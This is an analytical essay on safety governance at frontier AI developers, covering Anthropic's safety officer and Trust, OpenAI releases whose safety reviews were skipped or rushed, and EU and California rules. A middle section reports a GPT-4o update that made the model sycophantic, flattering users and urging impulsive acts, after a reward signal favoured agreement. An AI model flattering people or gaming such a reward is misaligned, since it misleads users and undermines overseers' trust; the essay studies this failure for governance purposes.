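The officer's approval covers development decisions as well as releases. Risk Reports also cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, including any that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy. When Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The public may therefore learn of the risk after staff have started using the model, but the officer should have had input before then.

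### What the board and the Trust may decide

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic says this legal form lets directors strike this balance but does not make them answerable to the public for how they do it. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to supply that accountability. The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors.

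The Trust's power grew in stages. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its public share offering, states that the Trust has authority to elect and remove a majority of the board.

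The board and the Trust have different rights depending on the decision.

| Decision | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Must approve | Receives it after approval | Receives it after approval |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Must approve | Must approve | Must approve |
| Choice of external reviewers | No stated role | Gives advice | Must approve |
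| Change to the policy | Propose it | Must approve | Gives advice |

Anthropic calls the comparison with competitors a marginal risk analysis. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive learns that the model launching on the 16th can also help someone make a pathogen and has a worse filter. He could argue that his own launch adds little danger because anyone Larkfield turned away would use the other model. He may well be right, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, and together they could release models that none of them would defend alone. Under Anthropic's policy, such an argument needs the "explicit approval" of both the board and the Trust if it plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

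Those are the clearest concurrence rights in the document, but the policy does not specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role. The chief executive and the officer could approve a report that treats it as one consideration among several, and then make the decision without anyone else's agreement. The directors would still receive the report and could object, but only after the decision.

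The Trust's right to approve external reviewers is easy to justify, since a company should not freely choose its own examiners. It's less obvious why the Trust, which was set up to keep Anthropic to its public purpose, only gives advice when the company rewrites its safety rules. This is partly because the Trust elects most of the directors who must approve the change.

External review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide whether the second condition is met, so the officer can make that finding alone. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to ask for an external review of any Risk Report. Reviewers receive the report within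 a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments ordinarily arrive after the chief executive and the officer have approved it.

The trustees' last resort, removing the chief executive, is too slow for a dispute about next week's launch. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, the Trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei. It would have to replace directors, who would then have to dismiss him. Anthropic's seven co-founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

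He also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The recent appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, fits that description. Anthropic says it chose him partly for his knowledge of economics. The company does list AI safety among the trustees' areas of expertise. Trustees without a technical background can also tell when an argument is evasive, and they can ask for outside help with the evidence. But they would find it hard to overrule a chief executive and an officer who both told them a safeguard worked.

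The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives this committee no role of its own, whereas OpenAI's committee can halt a release.

### How independent the officer is

The policy does not name the officer or exclude founders and executives from the post. It sets no fixed term and has no rule about who appoints or removes the officer. Because the officer is an employee, the chief executive can presumably replace them.

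The most serious weakness in the right is that the chief executive can replace an officer who refuses to sign. If Larkfield's officer refused on the 12th, the chief executive could appoint someone more agreeable on the 13th and have a signature by the 14th, without breaking any rule in a policy like Anthropic's. Colleagues would notice, however, and directors would ask questions. At Anthropic the consequences might be serious. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of its recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and they might leave if it abandoned one so openly.

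A co-founder in the post would be much harder to remove. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the founders' special share, so a founder could deal with Amodei almost as an equal. But each of the seven also held more than 240 million ordinary shares in September 2026, and could lose a great deal of money if a delay hurt the company. An officer hired from outside might have less money at stake, but also less standing. The policy does not specify which kind of officer to appoint.

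The officer's other duties also make it harder to be independent. The officer oversees the policy's implementation, including whether safety work has enough resources, and reviews major contracts. The officer therefore approves assessments of safeguards they helped put in place, which blurs the second line of the three lines model and makes it awkward to refuse a release over a weakness in their own programme.

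Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They have a choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The company must investigate promptly, protect the person who complained from retaliation, and give the board quarterly updates. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly.

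The Responsible Scaling Policy has no matching provision for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic has a separate policy on reporting noncompliance, which may fill the gap. In February 2026 it expanded the reporting channels and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to its framework's version history (Anthropic, 2026). But the policy protects people who report breaches, and an officer who loses her job after refusing to approve a release may not have reported one.

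About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures. The reviewer could find out whether the officer had signed a report but would not judge whether signing was wise.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic built the first version of the policy, in September 2023, around AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company had called the policy a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready.

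The promise always had an exception, though many people took it to be unconditional. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

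Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic now distinguishes between safeguards it will maintain regardless of what its competitors do and safeguards it recommends to the whole industry. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model became a recommendation.

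Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. In the first, it has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own protections are weaker than theirs. In both situations, Anthropic itself assesses its competitors. A revision in April 2026 clarified that it may also pause in any other circumstances if it thinks it should.

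Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change in its post announcing version 3.0. The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported to find out had unclear results. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

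The policy itself adds that if a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, although it supports what a company with competitors would want to do anyway.

Williams and Freund agree that the competitive problem is real, but think the revision makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted a lot of attention, but a report that admits the risk is too high and then justifies the release probably won't. They still came to view the revision more favourably, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and partly because they value the new reports. They would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a promise it would not keep.

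Others have complained about how easily the promises change. In May 2025, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article on the news site Obsolete, reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level without fully defining the fourth, despite a 2023 promise to do so. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The change appeared in a marked-up document on Anthropic's website, but the main version history did not highlight it.

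### What approval is worth under a looser standard

An officer with a list of required safeguards can refuse to sign because one is missing. The chief executive must then show that it is in place or ask the board to change the policy. Under version 3.4, the officer and the chief executive must often decide instead whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Sensible people can disagree about that even with the same evidence, so the chief executive can more easily treat the officer's refusal as excessive caution.

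The looser standard can also help the officer, who can now withhold approval because the overall risk seems too high. Under a checklist, she has weak grounds for refusing once every safeguard is in place, even if she is worried about a danger that nobody thought to list.

The old standard also depended on judgement more than its wording suggested. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold defined by the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Decisions therefore already involved discretion before the February revision. The revision removed a presumption that Anthropic would stop when it could not meet its standard. This presumption had favoured the officer whenever the evidence was unclear.

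The officer's approval now matters more, because fewer fixed rules prevent the release of a risky model. The approval is also harder to defend, because the officer has fewer written rules to cite. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the board to approve models above a certain capability. That would involve the directors before the release even if the chief executive and the officer agreed, and it would place little burden on the company.

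The officer's role in changing the policy may matter more than her approval of any single release. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them. If both must propose a change, a chief executive who cannot get the officer's approval under the existing rules also needs her help to weaken them, although he could still replace her.

### The delays of November 2026

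On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect its technology from theft and to make its models behave more reliably. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and restricted internal use of another while tests continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

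Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances its capabilities before using that model to help develop more powerful ones.

The officer's approval could be required for training, internal use and release. IANS attributes the decisions to Anthropic and Amodei and does not mention the officer. This is unsurprising, because under the policy Amodei needs the officer's approval to go ahead but not to delay. The officer may have demanded the delay, supported it or had no part in it.

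The decision to resume will be more informative. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Starting to train a frontier model is a development decision, so on the better reading of the policy the officer must be satisfied too. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that, under the 14-day rule, safety research on a new model can start as soon as the model is "approved for internal use", but does not identify who approves it. Amodei calls the measures first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time", and the company could name the officer when it does so.

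Outsiders can't verify much of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic had also already told investors in October that it had put off training a model for more than a month, so the delay was not entirely new. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and it makes the October filing better evidence of the delay than the essay.

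In the essay, Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that he sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to find this out and then stop. An officer who can withhold approval is an obvious part of the answer. That answer would be more convincing if the policy barred Amodei from replacing the officer without the board's consent and required someone to tell the directors whenever the officer refused to sign.

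## Releases where safety review was skipped, shortened or overridden

A right to approve a release has no effect if the people launching the model never ask for approval. According to former OpenAI insiders, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without asking for approval. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and uses its models in products such as the Bing search engine.

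### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one went to review before its first release or "downstream deployment". Putting an OpenAI model into Bing would presumably count as downstream deployment. The board's job included finding out what the model could do. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

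Microsoft described the board's role as review and did not say what would happen if the board objected. Former insiders speak of the board's "approval", which suggests a concurrence right. If they are correct, the board had more formal power than the Safety Advisory Group that OpenAI created two years later.

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo publicly alleged that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India. He said in a New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not get the board's approval first.

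His account is second-hand, but later reporting supports it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, also describes an unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, and adds that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about it. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had.

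It is less clear what harm the test did. Fortune (2023) found a November 2022 complaint on Microsoft's support forum from a user in India, who reported that a chatbot called Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not verify the exchange. Microsoft also told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 with "earlier models", so the reply may not have come from GPT-4.

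If the test required the board's approval, that right failed because nobody invoked it. A veto would not have helped either, since board members can't object to a test they haven't heard about. If its contract with Microsoft allowed it, OpenAI might have prevented the test by keeping GPT-4 out of Microsoft's live products until the board approved.

OpenAI warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because reducing the inaccurate and strange responses might take time. Microsoft went ahead despite this advice, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

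OpenAI's directors were badly placed to notice lapses in safety review. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In 2024 she said publicly that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on multiple occasions, and that OpenAI had announced ChatGPT without warning them (Fortune, 2024).

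Toner had voted to dismiss Altman, so she is not a neutral witness. But another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT's release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and has children with Musk, who was suing OpenAI. Still, the two accounts agree that the directors did not get even basic notice of the launch.

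### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval

In late 2023 a dispute arose over whether the Deployment Safety Board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit produced sworn evidence about the dispute.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Tasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, linked the dispute to GPT-4 Turbo. She testified that Altman had been dishonest about that model's launch and had misrepresented the legal department's position, according to a news report reposted by SarkariForms.

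Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofits for Musk's side. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his answer is not evidence that they were. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), OpenAI's lawyer responded by questioning Schizer's expertise and pointing out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion.

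Murati's evidence deserves the most weight because she heard Altman's statement herself and testified under oath. She now runs her own AI company, but she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss her testimony as a grudge. Her testimony shows that she thought he had misled her about the lawyers, but not that the review was skipped, since someone may have sent the model to the board anyway.

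The trial did not settle whether Altman misled Murati, because Musk's suit was about a separate question, whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

If the allegation is true, strengthening the board's right would not have helped, because Altman's position was that the right did not apply. Two rules might have helped. One would let the reviewers decide which models they review. The other would require a written opinion from the lawyer who grants any exemption, which Murati could then have asked to see. OpenAI's current framework includes something like the first rule, although leadership could still cite the sentence about filibusters.

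### One week of tests for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first major model to go through the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group had a consultation right. Under the original framework, which ETV Bharat quotes, the group reviewed all reports and sent them to leadership and the board of directors at the same time. Leadership made the decision, which the board could reverse. The Safety and Security Committee did not exist yet.

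OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May, and testers compressed the evaluations for catastrophic risk into a single week to meet it. Employees received invitations to a launch party before the tests had begun. A Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal reported these details, citing three anonymous people familiar with the events. They said some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one said, "We basically failed at the process."

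An anonymous representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team agreed that the tests had taken one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners. She said it had tested the model extensively, had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

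The team had also prepared for the short schedule. It held practice runs for several weeks and arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready as soon as the model was, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited. In April the representative had agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

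The advisers were consulted but had little time to think. There is no public evidence that a longer review would have found a serious danger, and even the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. A concurrence right would have let the group withhold its agreement until it had studied the results properly. That would probably have delayed the launch by days or weeks, and the same model might well have been released afterwards. A veto would have been less useful because the group would have had to object before it had found anything wrong.

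The fallback plan was sensible, but it applied only if the tests produced an alarming result. OpenAI could also have agreed to use the older version if the advisers ran out of time. The advisers could then have asked for another two weeks without cancelling a launch the whole company was expecting.

Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term dangers of AI, resigned a few days after GPT-4o's launch. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint was about the company in general, so it adds little to the evidence on the model's tests, but it suggests why employees might have seen one rushed week as part of a pattern.

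### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI later published a detailed account of the decision, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Nobody outside the company has confirmed all of it, but a company has little reason to falsely claim that it ignored a warning.

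The problem began in reinforcement learning, when OpenAI added a reward score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People often prefer responses that agree with them, so the new score probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check.

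Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the existing version. Those with the update seemed to like it. The safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

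OpenAI asked experienced staff to talk to the model, an exercise it calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these impressions, but launched it because the trial users had responded well. It now says launching was "the wrong call".

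By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

These testers assessed the model's general behaviour. They were consulted about the launch but had no formal power over it, and they were overruled. The Safety Advisory Group probably had no reason to review the update, since a personality change does not obviously risk the severe harms the group deals with.

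A veto would have prevented the launch only if someone had used it, and a tester who thinks that a model feels slightly off, but can't say why, will probably not block a release that has passed every test. A concurrence right would have had a better chance of preventing the launch because someone would have had to state that the model's behaviour was acceptable. Even then, a tester with only a vague doubt might have signed.

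A short delay would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to run a different test. More trial users would probably have given the same misleading feedback, because people tend to like being flattered. The testers' unease was a reason to look for something the existing measures could not detect, and a duty to give reasons might have prompted OpenAI to do so. If someone had been required to write down why OpenAI was overruling its testers, they would have written that users liked the model, and a colleague might have asked whether users liked it because it agreed with them. This is easier to see in hindsight.

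Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it lacks a precise measurement of them and when user trials look good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions and sometimes to invite volunteers to try a model early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

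The most significant change is a commitment to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", but OpenAI does not specify who gives the approval or whether that person can be overruled. If the manager responsible for the launch also approves the behaviour, the testers are still only advisers. The commitment would be much stronger if OpenAI required a named person outside the product team to agree to each launch.

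### Other releases in 2025 and 2026

A developer can avoid a full review by deciding that a release does not need one. In spring 2025, security researchers raised concerns about OpenAI's GPT-4.1. OpenAI told CyberScoop that its framework applied to releases that could plausibly reach a capability threshold and whose risks a Safeguards Report did not already address. It also cited an earlier policy of prioritising safety tests for models more powerful than the industry's current best.

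This is a reasonable way to ration testers' time, and the concerns about GPT-4.1 do not show that anyone skipped a required step. But it makes the first judgement of a model's abilities very important, because a model that seems unremarkable may never reach the testers who would check that judgement. A concurrence right would not affect such a release unless it also covered the choice of which models to review.

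The dispute over Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 was about a changed promise, and there is no evidence that the company overruled a reviewer.

In the better-documented cases from 2026, companies held models back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers may have become more careful, but it is too early to conclude that nobody skipped a review that year, because outsiders often learn about skipped reviews much later. The India test became public about two years after it happened, and the sworn evidence about GPT-4 Turbo took two and a half years to emerge.

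## What AI laws and other developers' frameworks require

A company that skips its own safety review usually breaks only its own rules, or at most a contract with a partner. Since 2025, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to regulate how developers manage severe risks. The two main sets of rules in force in December 2026 are the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53. Neither requires a developer to consult a safety officer before a release or to get her agreement. But both require the developer to follow its own safety framework, so a right that the company writes into that framework can gain legal force.

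### The officer's place in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

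The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a developer can meet the Act's safety duties. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

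A signatory to the Code must define who in the company is responsible for managing risk. The Code names four responsibilities and describes a model way to assign them, which closely follows the three lines model.

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products |
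| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

A safety officer would normally be the executive in charge of support and monitoring. She carries out risk assessments, so she writes the evidence rather than only reviewing the product team's. She "must not also be responsible for" the business activities that may create the risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no such rule for its officer.

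The model arrangement is optional. A developer that adopts all of it can presume that it has met the requirement, but others may divide the responsibilities to suit their own structures. Someone must support and monitor the company's risk management, but that person need not be an independent executive.

Even under the model arrangement, the officer has no formal part in the release decision, and no one has to ask for her view or wait for her signature before a launch.

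### Who has to find the risk acceptable

The Code's firmest rule is that signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The rule covers internal use as well as releases, but it does not specify who makes the determination, so a chief executive can make it against the safety officer's advice.

The company must write its criteria for the release decision in its framework, justify them, and leave a safety margin for tests that understate the danger and safeguards that people get around, so the chief executive can't decide on any basis he likes. At Larkfield, the officer could argue that no sensible margin allows a launch on the 15th when the re-test ends on the 21st. That is a good argument, but the chief executive would decide whether it was right.

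Signatories must also give reasons to the Commission's AI Office for every model they release, whether or not anyone objected. For each model, they must send the office a report with "a detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and a description of how the company decided to proceed.

It is unclear whether the description must mention an officer's objection, but the better reading is that it must. The doubt arises because the Code specifically calls for information on whether outsiders, including independent evaluators, influenced the decision, but has no matching provision for the company's own staff. A chief executive could therefore argue that he may describe a thorough internal review without mentioning that the reviewer wanted to wait. However, a description that omits the risk officer's refusal hardly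 explains how the company made the decision. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Their taskforce, which the European Commission says is chaired by the AI Office and helps them apply the Code consistently, could settle the question.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept the full version up to 15 business days late if it considers the company to be acting in good faith, but the company must still send its reasons for releasing the model without delay. The office does not have to approve those reasons before launch, so they can embarrass a chief executive afterwards but won't delay the release.

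Some of the Code's other provisions would help an officer do her job. Management must monitor whether people with risk responsibilities have enough staff, money and computing power, and "access to information and knowledge". An officer who received a file without the page about the patch could cite that provision. The Code also recommends, as Kodama and Chen note, giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release, whereas OpenAI's testers had one week with GPT-4o.

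The Code requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, and it lists open challenge as one of seven examples of what such a culture looks like. Kodama and Chen overstate this a little when they write that signatories must allow staff to challenge risk decisions. A company would probably be in breach if nobody dared to object, but not if it heard an objection and ignored it.

### How the EU enforces these duties

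The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For companies that follow the Code, the Commission focuses on checking that they adhere to it, according to its *General FAQ*.

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

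The regulator's power to restrict access resembles a veto, but the regulator may learn of a problem only after the launch. A safety officer could warn it earlier. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person reasonably believes to be true, and the AI Office takes such reports through an online tool. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that employees whose contracts fall under EU law would also gain enforceable protection in August 2026.

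### California requires a review but no reviewer

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that might have taken effect a year earlier.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its strictest duties on large frontier developers, which train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

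The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, two of which bear on a safety officer. One is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company. The other is "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure the company carries out its own processes.

Because the review must happen "as part of the decision", a company that planned to review its safeguards only after launch would fall short. But the law does not specify who reviews them, and it requires neither a safety officer nor a second opinion. A framework under which the chief executive alone reads the assessment shortly before launch would arguably comply.

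A large developer releasing a new model must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It does not have to publish its safety officer's advice or its reasons for rejecting it. It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that skipped a promised review and then claimed to have done it could therefore commit two violations.

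Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, this is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, while the EU's limit is 3% of turnover.

### Protection for an officer who objects

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes most safety officers.

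The law protects a safety officer's report to "a person with authority over the covered employee" as well as one to the government, so a memo to the chief executive can qualify.

A safety officer who sues for retaliation must first show that her report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A company that fired safety researchers for a breach of trust, as OpenAI did in October 2026, would have to prove in court that it would have fired them for that reason anyway, if the researchers could show that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal.

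The law protects an officer who reports a danger better than one who warns that a danger hasn't been ruled out. Suppose Larkfield's officer writes to the chief executive on the 12th that nobody knows whether the patch works, and he dismisses her the next day. Larkfield's lawyers would argue that an unfinished test is not a specific and substantial danger. She could answer that a model with a known route to pathogen instructions is dangerous until someone shows otherwise. A court might agree with either side. It could order temporary relief against the retaliation while it decided, but that would not stop the launch.

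Large developers must also have an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or senior officer of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. This lets a safety officer reach the board without going through the chief executive, although a quarterly update may arrive long after the launch she was worried about.

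### When a company's own promise becomes binding

SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks. If Larkfield were large enough and its framework barred releasing any model without the safety officer's written agreement, launching on the 15th over her refusal could cost it up to $1 million. The officer could also report the launch as a violation of the law without having to establish that the model was dangerous.

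How much a safety officer gains from a company's promise to consult her depends on its wording. A company can clearly break a promise that "leadership will consult the safety officer before every release", but it's hard to see how it could break a promise that decisions "may be reviewed" with her.

The promise must also be in the document that the law covers. OpenAI sets out its advisory group's most definite responsibilities in the *Preparedness Framework*, not in the newer document it wrote to comply with SB 53. A similar question arises for Anthropic, which published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Its officer's right to approve releases is in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

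The law defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Both companies' older documents seem to fit that description, so the attorney general could argue that they are binding too. The companies would presumably reply that the law requires one framework and that they have identified it. Until a court decides, an officer whose rights appear only in the older document cannot be sure that those rights are legally enforceable.

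A company can also change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. A chief executive with the power to amend the framework might delete the officer's right, launch the model two days later and publish his reasons the following month. The attorney general could argue that the company had to follow the version on its website until it published a new one, but the law does not address this directly. The officer's right is safer if the board must approve any change to it, as Anthropic's board must.

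In Europe, signatories to the Code promise to carry out the processes in their frameworks, and the Commission checks whether they do. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of any new version within five business days of confirming it, with a record of what changed and why. At least once a year, they must assess whether they followed the framework and give reasons for any lapses. Breaking a framework is a separate offence in California but not in Europe, where the Code is a way of showing compliance with the AI Act. The Commission would probably have to treat a breach as evidence that the developer had failed in its duties under the Act.

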